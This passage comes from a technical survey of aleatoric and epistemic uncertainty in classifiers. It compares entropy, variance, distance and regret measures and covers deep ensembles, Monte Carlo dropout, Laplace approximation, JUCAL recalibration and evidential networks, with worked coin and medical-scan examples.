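The prior affects this split even more than it affects the prediction. Before any tosses, Beta(50, 50) and Beta(0.1, 0.1) both predict 50%, but epistemic uncertainty is 0.7% of the total under the first prior and 81% under the second. Suppose each input in a dataset has its own $q$, drawn from one of these priors, and appears only once. Half the labels would be heads under either prior, so we could not tell from the data which split is right. This is the same problem as with the ambiguous and mixed groups of X-rays, and a second-order distribution does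 not solve it.

### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but argue that its terms don't measure what their names suggest. They list properties that such measures should have and give examples of beliefs about a two-class problem for which the split lacks those properties.

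Wimmer and colleagues' main example is the uniform $Q$. They take it to represent complete ignorance, so they expect its epistemic part to be as large as possible, but it is only 0.28 bits, while the aleatoric part is 0.72 bits. An even mixture of "certainly yes" and "certainly no" has the maximum epistemic part, 1 bit, even though someone with that belief is not completely ignorant, because they know that the outcome is not random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

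They also object that the epistemic part changes when a belief shifts without changing shape. They report 0.04 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 for one between 0.45 and 0.85. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the second figure seems to be an error, but the objection is sound. The change is easier to see when the belief has only two equally likely values. The mutual information is 0.029 bits if those values are 40% and 60%, and 0.108 if they are 80% and 100%.

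They also wrote, incorrectly, that mutual information can fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), who include Wimmer, proved that it cannot in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, a paper on variance-based measures. Mutual information is the average of the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)$, which is convex in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality, spreading each value of $p$ around itself cannot lower that average. The incorrect claim still appears, for example in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026).

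I think Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the aleatoric part matters most in practice, because people rely on that number when they decide that more data wouldn't help.

The expected entropy is an estimate of the true aleatoric uncertainty, and it depends on the learner's epistemic uncertainty. With a uniform $Q$, the true value could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is the average. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. The images were equally ambiguous throughout, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to about 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and the aleatoric estimate rose, while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

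Finally, they object to adding the two parts together. If total and epistemic uncertainty both start at the same maximum, the aleatoric part must start at zero, even for a fair coin. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reply that the sum makes sense if each part is understood as an expected loss. The total is the expected loss of the best prediction given $Q$, the aleatoric part is the expected loss that would remain after learning $p$, and the epistemic part is the difference. On this reading, the aleatoric part is an average over the learner's beliefs, so it need not equal the true value.

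### A defect or a different question

Whether 0.28 bits is too low for a uniform belief depends on what the number is for. Under the even mixture, one toss would reveal everything about the coin, so it provides 1 bit. Under the uniform belief, one toss would provide little information about $q$, and learning $q$ exactly wouldn't help much in predicting the next toss, because most of the possible coins are quite unpredictable. The values 0.28 and 1 are right if the number is meant to measure how much knowing $p$ would improve the prediction of the next label.

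Epistemic uncertainty can also be judged by how much data it would take to learn $p$. One toss is enough under the mixture, but under the uniform belief it takes about 2,500 tosses to estimate a $q$ near 0.5 with a standard error of 1 percentage point. By this standard, the uniform belief is much further from knowing $p$, as Wimmer and colleagues say, and mutual information is the wrong measure.

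No measure can satisfy all of their requirements, however. Suppose we replace each possible coin of bias $q$ in the uniform belief with a coin that always lands heads, with probability $q$, or always lands tails, with probability $1-q$. The mean stays the same, and the belief spreads out as far as it can, becoming the even mixture. If more spread means strictly more epistemic uncertainty, the mixture must rank above the uniform belief. Under the weaker requirement that more spread never lowers epistemic uncertainty, the uniform belief can tie with the mixture but not rank above it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) likewise reports that no measure satisfies all five of the properties it considers.

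Sale, Bengs and colleagues changed the requirement so that the even mixture of certainties should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, and the uniform belief need only have the highest total uncertainty. This fits the clear X-ray better, because all the uncertainty about that scan comes from what the network failed to learn.

### Variance, distance and other losses

The account in terms of losses works for any proper scoring rule. If $L(r,p)$ is the expected loss of predicting $r$ when the true probabilities are $p$, then

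$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\bar p,p)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(p,p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\bar p,p)-L(p,p)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Cross-entropy gives the entropy split, squared error gives a split of the variance, and a loss of 1 per wrong guess gives the expected regret from the previous section. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* concludes that such measures can differ without contradicting each other, because each follows from a different loss.

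The next table compares the epistemic parts for several beliefs about a coin. It includes a distance-based measure, explained below, and each column is scaled so that the even mixture scores 1.

| Belief about $q$ | Mutual information | Variance | Distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
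| 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Uniform, 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uniform, 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

The **variance** measure applies the earlier split by the law of total variance to each class separately, so the epistemic part for class $k$ is $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$. This part no longer changes when a belief shifts without changing shape, which answers one of Wimmer and colleagues' objections, but it still isn't largest for the uniform belief.

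That invariance can be a drawback when probabilities are close to zero. Suppose a patient's risk of a rare disease is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The variance is the same as if the risk were equally likely to be 49.1% or 50.9%, but the mutual information is about 30 times higher. A doctor deciding whether to screen for the disease would probably care much more about the uncertainty in the first case, where one possible risk is 19 times the other.

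The variance split also shows which classes are uncertain. In Sale and colleagues' 2024 paper, an ensemble classified images from 1,014 body scans of people with melanoma, lymphoma, lung cancer or no malignant lesions. For one image, both kinds of uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for lymphoma and lung cancer, which suggested asking an expert to label more examples of those two. One can also calculate entropies class by class, but *Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that their sum does not give the usual mutual information.

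**Distance.** Sale, Bengs and colleagues define each kind of uncertainty as the distance from $Q$ to the nearest belief that lacks it. For epistemic uncertainty, that is the nearest belief with all its weight on one probability vector. For aleatoric uncertainty, it is the nearest mixture of certainties, and for total uncertainty, the nearest single certainty. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one has to move and how far. This gives

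$$\text{total} = 1-\max_k \bar p_k, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k p_k\big], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \tfrac12 \min_r \mathbb{E}\,\|p-r\|_1 .$$

These measures satisfy all the properties proposed with them, but the aleatoric and epistemic parts need not add up to the total. For the uniform belief between 0.45 and 0.85, the unscaled parts are 0.34 and 0.10 respectively, while the total is 0.35. The total also depends on $Q$ only through its average, which was one of the original criticisms of entropy. For a Dirichlet distribution, computing the aleatoric part requires simulation and computing the epistemic part requires numerical optimisation.

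**Regret.** Regret differs from the other measures in the last row of the table, where almost all the weight between 0.45 and 0.85 is above one half, so learning $q$ would rarely change the best guess. Regret is therefore a good measure for someone who has to choose a class, but a poor one if they need the probability itself.

**Pairwise divergence.** Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier's 2024 paper also considers a measure that Schweighofer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It replaces the divergence of each $p$ from the average with the divergence between two independent draws from $Q$, so the total depends on the spread of $Q$ as well as its mean. After 2 tosses, the epistemic part is 0.25 nats instead of 0.110. But for the even mixture, the epistemic part is infinite. The total also now corresponds to predicting with one randomly drawn $p$, which has a higher expected loss than predicting with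 the average.

The choice between mutual information and variance as the measure of disagreement often makes little difference in experiments. Sale, Hofman and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and used disagreement among the networks to detect handwritten digits. The AUROC was 89.5% with mutual information and 88.2% with variance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the figures were 76.0% and 76.1%.

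Regret differs more from the other measures. When Hofman and colleagues used ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images from CIFAR-100, mutual information scored 86.0%, variance 85.2% and regret 76.2%. But when they used the three measures to choose training examples, regret produced the most accurate classifiers on every dataset shown in the main paper. This does not necessarily contradict the poor results for regret that Paplhám and colleagues reported, because Hofman and colleagues compared regret only with other epistemic measures, not with softmax entropy. According to *probly* (2026), the entropy split remains standard practice despite the criticism.

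### What the numbers can estimate

All of these measures describe a belief, which may be wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* makes this explicit by scoring the model's predictions against the true probabilities $p^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k p_k \log p^*_k\Big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big].$$

The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric parts. The first term is a bias, and calculating it requires knowing $p^*$. If every model in an ensemble predicts a 50% chance of heads for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the epistemic part is zero and the bias is 0.51 nats.

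Even a reasonable belief about a coin can give a poor estimate of how much more data would reduce the uncertainty. After 1 head in 2 tosses, the mutual information is 0.110 nats, which is the average reduction over all the coins that Beta(2, 2) allows. People often read it as the reduction for the particular coin being tossed, which can be quite different. If that coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave the entropy at 0.693, a reduction of zero. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy will fall to 0.325, a reduction of 0.368.

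In the simulations of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, errors of this kind were large with little data and shrank as the number of observations grew towards 1,000. They occur because mutual information relies on the current belief to predict future data, and that belief is least reliable when data are scarce.

Mutual information is still useful for choosing data. In the same paper's experiments, total entropy tended to be a better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, but choosing examples by mutual information produced better classifiers. The paper's explanation is that choosing the next example depends on how much the model would learn from one more label, and mutual information estimates this more accurately than it estimates the effect of unlimited data. A score's success in selecting data is therefore weak evidence that it measures reducible uncertainty.

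New information can even increase the epistemic part. Young gives an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins out of sight and trying to predict the first. Knowing the second coin would not help, so the mutual information between them is zero. If someone then reveals whether the coins match, the first coin is still 50–50, but knowing the second would now determine it, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit. The total uncertainty is unchanged, but all of it has moved from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part.

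## Estimating epistemic uncertainty with Bayesian methods and ensembles

For a coin, Bayes' rule updates a belief about a single probability and gives the second-order distribution exactly. A neural network has weights, often millions, and each setting of the weights produces a class-probability vector for every input. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the weights and derive the second-order distribution from it.

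### From weights to class probabilities

Let $w$ stand for all the weights and $\hat p(x; w)$ for the softmax output they produce. Given a prior $p(w)$ and $n$ training examples, the posterior is

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_{y_i}(x_i; w).$$

A Bayesian neural network keeps the whole posterior distribution over the weights, whereas ordinary training keeps only one good setting. As with the coins, the posterior takes the number of examples into account. To get $Q$ for an input $x$, we draw many weight vectors from the posterior and compute the softmax output for each. The average of these outputs is the prediction, and the entropy split measures their spread.

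In the earlier example with one measurement, the logits were $2x$ for group B and 0 for group A. Suppose a small training set leaves the weight uncertain, with a normal posterior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. At $x=1$, the average probability of group B is 84%, compared with 88% for a weight of exactly 2. At $x=10$, most sampled weights give a probability close to 0 or 1, and the average is 97.5%, whereas the single network's probability was about two billionths below 1. However large $x$ gets, the average never exceeds 97.7%, which is the posterior probability that the weight is positive.

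That is better than near-certainty, but still far too confident about a patient who may belong to neither group. The posterior accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not about whether the log-odds follow a line. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, found a similar problem in real architectures. They began with infinitely wide networks, where exact Bayesian inference is possible, and found that it does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs well.

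Uncertainty about the weights also differs from uncertainty about the probabilities. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* points out that such redundancy can leave a lot of uncertainty about the weights even when the data have fully identified the function. Only the spread of the outputs matters for $Q$.

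The posterior has to be approximated because there are too many settings of the weights to sum the right-hand side of the formula over all of them. Even 1,000 weights with ten candidate values each would give $10^{1000}$ settings.

### Deep ensembles

The simplest approximation is to train the network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced this method, known as a deep ensemble, in 2017.

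1. Choose one architecture and a number of members $M$, often five.
2. Train each member on the full training set, from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order.
3. For a new input, run all $M$ networks. Average their probabilities to get the prediction, and compute the mutual information from their disagreement.

An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much compute to train and run as one network, and $M$ times as much storage. Kirsch (2024) explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* why we can treat the members as rough samples from a posterior. Different starting points lead to different good solutions, the random order of the examples adds noise, and the usual penalty on large weights acts like a prior. The procedure is not exact Bayesian inference, and nobody chooses the implied prior deliberately.

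Suppose two five-member ensembles use a scan to predict the probability that a patient needs a cast. In one, every member predicts 0.5. In the other, the members predict 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Both ensembles average 0.5, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The entropies of the five varied predictions are 0.286, 0.469, 1, 0.469 and 0.286 bits, which average 0.502 bits.

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
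|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |

Five members are a small sample, however. If half of all the networks that training could produce predict 0 and the other half predict 1, the mutual information over all of them is 1 bit. There is a 1 in 16 chance that five randomly trained members all predict the same class, in which case the ensemble's estimate of the mutual information would be zero.

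### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of a network's activations to zero at each step and scales up the rest. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on. Each input runs through a single trained network many times with different activations missing, and the outputs are treated like those of an ensemble. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction takes many passes. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) used 20 passes and dropped 25% of the activations. It also tested DropConnect, a variant that drops weights instead.

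The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which someone has to choose, and on how many contributions make up each logit. Suppose a logit of 2 is the sum of four contributions of 0.5, and dropout removes each with probability one half and doubles the ones it keeps. The logit then has a standard deviation of 1. If the same logit is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.02, the standard deviation is only 0.2. The number of training examples affects the spread only through the learned weights, so nothing guarantees that the spread shrinks at the right rate as data accumulate.

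### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that matches its peak and the curvature there.

We can check this on the coins, using the log-odds $z$ of heads as the only weight. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the curvature at the peak is $(n+2)/4$ after $n$ tosses that split evenly, so the normal distribution has variance $4/(n+2)$. After 2 tosses, the standard deviation is 1, and the middle 95% converts back to probabilities of 12% to 88%, compared with the exact 9% to 91%. After 2,000 tosses, the approximation gives 47.8% to 52.2%, which matches the exact answer. The method works best with plenty of data, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters least.

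For a network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Go through the training set once more to estimate the second derivatives of the total loss at the trained weights.
3. Add the curvature from the prior, and use the inverse of the resulting matrix as the covariance of the weights.
4. Sample weights from this normal distribution. Alternatively, treat the logits as linear in the weights near the peak, which gives a normal distribution over the logits directly.

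The method needs only one training run and works on an already trained network. But for 25 million weights, the matrix in the second step would have about $6\times10^{14}$ entries, so people simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. A more basic limitation is that the normal distribution covers only the area around one solution. It leaves out other solutions that fit the data equally well but give different answers for an unfamiliar scan.

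### Predictions from Gaussian logits without sampling

Several methods end with a normal, or Gaussian, distribution over the logits, and it then has to pass through the softmax. The average softmax output has no exact formula, so people usually draw hundreds of logit vectors and average the results. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid the sampling by replacing the exponential in the softmax with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, or with the similar logistic sigmoid. If a logit has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the average of $\Phi$ over it is exactly $\Phi\big(\mu_k/\sqrt{1+\sigma_k^2}\big)$. Dividing by the sum over the classes gives the approximate prediction

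$$\bar p_k \approx \frac{\Phi\big(\mu_k/\sqrt{1+\sigma_k^2}\big)}{\sum_{j}\Phi\big(\mu_j/\sqrt{1+\sigma_j^2}\big)}.$$

Suppose the mean logits for a cast, a splint and no treatment are 1, −1 and −2. The formula gives 82%, 16% and 2% if the logits have no variance, and 60%, 27% and 14% if each has a variance of 3. Similar formulas for the squares of the probabilities give a Dirichlet distribution with approximately the right spread, and one can compute the mutual information directly from that distribution.

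The network has to train with the new function, using a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that predictions from the formula were at least as well calibrated as those from 1,000 samples. With the sigmoid and a last-layer Laplace approximation, the calibration error was 1.0% for the formula and 1.5% for sampling. The formula saves a modest amount of time on a large network, since 1,000 samples add about 7% to the time for one pass through a ResNet-50, but the saving matters more for small networks on embedded devices.

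The formula ignores correlations between classes. It also assumes the Gaussian is correct, so it removes sampling error but leaves any error in the variances. This matters for one of the tested methods, a "heteroscedastic" classifier that learns the variances of its logits directly from the labels. With one label per input, the labels alone can't determine whether the variance represents ignorance or noise.

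### Errors that every member shares

When all five networks in the ensemble predict 0.5, their predictions don't differ, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. These estimates are correct if the scan is ambiguous. But they would be the same if the scan were clear and all five networks failed to classify it, in which case the uncertainty would be epistemic.

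In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman trace the problem to the variety of things that "epistemic" covers, and they distinguish five sources. The table adds an example of each and remedies drawn partly from a similar list in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*.

| Source | Example | What would reduce it | Does a deep ensemble detect it? |
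|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No network of the chosen kind can represent the true probabilities | A more flexible model | No |
| Estimation bias | Regularisation pulls every network towards 50% on rare fractures | More data or weaker regularisation | No |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample of patients would have given different probabilities | More data | Not directly |
| Procedural uncertainty | Different starting weights would have given different probabilities | Better optimisation or averaging | Yes |
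| Distributional uncertainty | A new scanner changes how fractures look | Data from the new scanner | Not reliably |

The bias-variance decomposition makes the gap precise. Imagine training on many possible datasets with many random starts, and let $g$ be the softmax of the average logits. For cross-entropy, the expected loss on an input is

$$\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,g)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

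Bias and variance are both epistemic, but an ensemble can estimate only the variance.

For example, suppose the true probability of needing a cast is 90%, and training is equally likely to produce a network that predicts 60% or one that predicts 80%. The noise is then 0.325 nats, the bias 0.107 and the variance 0.025, so the bias is more than four times the variance. An ensemble with equal numbers of both networks would give an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.587 nats and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.024. It would overstate the noise by 80% and miss most of the reducible error, which is the sum of the bias and the variance.

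Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a regression problem, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. The true curve is $\sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, which oscillates rapidly near $x=0$ and flattens out beyond $x=0.4$. The noise has a variance of $x^4$, so it is almost absent on the left and large on the right. Each network outputs a predicted mean and a predicted noise variance. Since the loss rewards a variance that matches the squared errors, the variance it aims for is

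$$\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x),$$

where $f$ is the true curve, $\hat f$ the predicted mean and $\sigma^2$ the true noise variance. At $x=0.2$ the noise variance is 0.0016. A network that misses the curve by 0.5 there should report about 0.25.

On the left, regularisation kept the networks in their ensemble from following the oscillations, so they all missed the curve in much the same way. The ensemble gave high estimates of aleatoric uncertainty where there was hardly any noise, and low estimates of epistemic uncertainty where its predictions were worst. Someone who trusted these estimates would not collect more data in the region that needed it most. Increasing the training set from 50 points to 500 made the ensemble more confident without correcting the error on the left.

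### Retraining is different from collecting new data

The coin also shows that the variance term can misstate epistemic uncertainty when it is estimated from an ensemble. Fitting the probability of heads to the same 2,000 tosses gives 50% every time. An ensemble of such fits would have zero variance, even if there were only two tosses. New sets of 2,000 tosses would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, which is also the standard deviation of the exact posterior. Neural networks trained on the same data do differ in their predictions, but only because training can end at many different solutions, so the size of those differences need not match the uncertainty that the data leave.

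Jiménez and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on the regression problem by drawing 20 datasets of 100 training points and training ten networks on each. The variance of the predictions across all 200 networks, averaged over the test inputs, was 0.041. A deep ensemble's variance was only 0.007. With 500 training points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

A natural remedy is the bootstrap, which trains each member on a random resample of the training set. In the experiment it did no better, with 0.006 and 0.003. One reason may be that resampling can't introduce an outcome missing from the data. If two coin tosses both land heads, for example, every resample also contains two heads, so every member predicts heads with 100% probability.

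Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Their own results support this for ensembles and dropout, but some Bayesian methods gave estimates that were too high. With 100 points, a Laplace approximation gave a variance of 4.2 and the sampler Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 2.1, both at least 50 times the measured variation. The researchers attribute the high estimates from such methods to a failure to learn the task.

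### Disagreement can shrink as networks grow

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reports that on handwritten digits from MNIST, mutual information fell as networks grew, although accuracy did not. One might expect the opposite, because larger networks can fit the same data in more ways and so could disagree more. The experiments used networks with two hidden layers and varied the layer size and the number of training images. They were run with ensembles of ten networks and, separately, with Monte Carlo dropout using 30 passes.

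For the CIFAR-10 photographs, large networks with few training images should have had the highest epistemic uncertainty, but theirs was lower than that of smaller networks or of equally large ones with more data. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". There, the networks disagreed less about house numbers than about photographs like the ones they had trained on, so using mutual information to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC below 50%. Small networks with many training images failed in the same way, which the hole does not explain. In ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a much more capable architecture, disagreement also increased with training set size up to about 1,000 images.

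Kirsch proposes an explanation based on ensembles of ensembles. If half of all trained networks would predict 0 for some input and half would predict 1, the mutual information between single networks is 1 bit. If we instead treat the average of twelve networks as one model and compare many such models, their predictions cluster around 0.5 and the mutual information falls to about 0.06 bits. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but averaging hides their disagreement. Kirsch observed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he grouped them into larger sub-ensembles, up to two groups of twelve, the measured disagreement about house numbers fell sharply and detection became slightly worse.

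A wide network may do something similar internally, since each layer adds up the contributions of many units. The dropout example above, where 100 small contributions produced a fifth of the spread of four large ones, shows how this could happen. To test the idea, Kirsch searched one wide digit classifier for ten sub-networks that each performed well on their own. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. But the sub-networks' average entropy-based detection of unfamiliar images was worse than the original network's. Kirsch says the experiment is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

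An ensemble can still detect unfamiliar inputs well when its members disagree less. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers at widths from 1 to 128 times a base size and used Fashion-MNIST clothing as unfamiliar images. The average mutual information was 0.188 higher for clothing than for digits at the smallest width and only 0.100 higher at the largest, but the AUROC rose from 82.4% to 84.8%. The AUROC depends only on how the images rank, so it doesn't change when all the values shrink together. A fixed threshold is affected, however. If a hospital consults a radiologist whenever the mutual information exceeds 0.1 bits, a larger network could stop triggering the rule even though it has learned no more about the difficult scans.

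It is also unclear how much of the shrinkage is an error, because whether a larger network should be more uncertain under Bayes' rule depends on the prior. The results for large networks with few images are harder to justify, because the ranking also fails there.

### The case for ensembles

Despite these problems, ensembles have often done better than the alternatives. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on image segmentation, the task of classifying every pixel. It used three medical datasets in which several experts had outlined lung nodules, tumours or parts of the eye. An ensemble of five ordinary softmax networks did best overall, ahead of more complicated models designed to represent ambiguity.

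Christensen and colleagues suggest that independent training runs find different solutions, while methods that use only one run stay close to a single solution. They found that epistemic uncertainty collapsed more with dropout than with ensembles. But even with ensembles, it averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty. Scaling the epistemic part by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part did not help.

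Ensembles are also harder to misconfigure. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained classifiers to recognise facial expressions from photographs that ten people had labelled. They found that the ensemble was the most accurate, at 77.8% compared with 74.8% for a single network, and judged that it best separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Flipout, which learns a normal distribution for each weight, reached 70.1% and gave zero epistemic uncertainty on the five most ambiguous images.

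Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori attribute the zero to Flipout's reduction of random variation during training. A likelier cause may be that they had disabled the prior, which normally penalises distributions that are too narrow. Without it, nothing in the training loss preserves the spread in the network's weights. An ensemble has no prior setting to disable, but its spread still depends on choices such as the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which people usually make without considering how much the ensemble's members will disagree.

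### Recalibrating the spread

Because those choices affect the two kinds of uncertainty differently, an ensemble can be too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling of the average prediction can't correct both, since one temperature moves all predictions in the same direction. Heiss and colleagues designed JUCAL to adjust the two separately. It takes the logits $f_m(x)$ of each trained member and their average $\bar f(x)$, and computes

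$$\bar p(x) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature for the individual members, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between them. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples.

Suppose a two-member ensemble sorts scans into two classes. On a familiar scan, both members give a cast log-odds of 2. On an unfamiliar scan, one gives 4 and the other gives 0.

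| Setting | Familiar scan | Unfamiliar scan |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88% | 74% |
| $c_1 = 0.8$, $c_2 = 2$ | 92% | 54% |

The correction raises the confidence where the members agree and lowers it where they do not.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. On most of the twelve datasets, a five-member ensemble with JUCAL had a lower test loss than a 50-member ensemble with ordinary temperature scaling, and used about a tenth of the compute per prediction. As expected, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-member ensembles corrected with JUCAL was lower with the full training set than with a tenth of it on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend.

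The held-out loss depends only on the averaged prediction, so a value of $c_2$ that gives a low loss does not prove that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is right. If the held-out examples include few unfamiliar inputs, they provide little evidence about how much to scale the disagreement on such inputs. JUCAL also can't correct an error that all the members share. When all five networks predict 0.5 for a clear scan, their differences are zero, and multiplying them by any $c_2$ leaves the prediction at 0.5 and the epistemic uncertainty at zero.

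## Training a single network to report its own epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble needs several networks, or many passes through one, to produce a second-order distribution. Training one network to output the distribution directly takes less compute. Its last layer gives the $K$ parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution instead of $K$ probabilities, and a low total count $\alpha_0$ indicates high epistemic uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* and evidential deep learning introduced versions of this idea in 2018. The training data contain labels but no counts, so the network has to learn what total to output from something other than the labels.

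### Evidence in place of probabilities

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a function that outputs non-negative numbers, such as a ReLU. They interpret the output $e_k$ as the evidence for class $k$ and set

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}.$$

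With no evidence, the Dirichlet is uniform and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. In the earlier example, five of seven patients with the same scan needed a cast and two needed a splint. The evidence is 5, 2 and 0, so the Dirichlet parameters are 6, 3 and 1. They sum to 10, and $u$ is 3/10, or 0.3. A Dirichlet(600, 300, 100) gives the same class probabilities, but its $u$ is 0.003.

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses for a label $y$. In the table, $y_k$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The digamma function $\psi$ behaves roughly like a logarithm, and for whole numbers $\psi(n)-\psi(m) = \frac1m + \dots + \frac1{n-1}$.

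| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Log-loss of the average prediction | $\log\alpha_0 - \log\alpha_y$ |
| Average log-loss | $\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)$ |
| Average squared error | $\sum_k \left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \dfrac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{\alpha_0+1}\right]$ |

They chose the third because the other two produced excessive evidence and less stable results in their experiments. They also added a regulariser, described later in this section.

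In one demonstration, Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. When trained on digits and shown letters, the evidential network also gave less confident predictions than dropout, an ensemble and two kinds of Bayesian network. For that comparison, however, they measured every method by the entropy of its average prediction, so it tested total uncertainty and provides little evidence about whether $u$ measures the epistemic part.

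### Teaching the count with unfamiliar examples

Malinin and Gales supply the missing information by hand. Their Prior Network sets $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ and trains on two datasets, one familiar and one out-of-distribution, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha))\big].$$

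The target for an unfamiliar input is the uniform Dirichlet. For a familiar input, the target $\hat\alpha$ is a sharp Dirichlet concentrated near certainty on the input's label, and the researcher chooses the sum of its parameters in advance. With two classes and a sum of 100, for example, the targets might be (99, 1) for "cast" and (1, 99) for "no cast".

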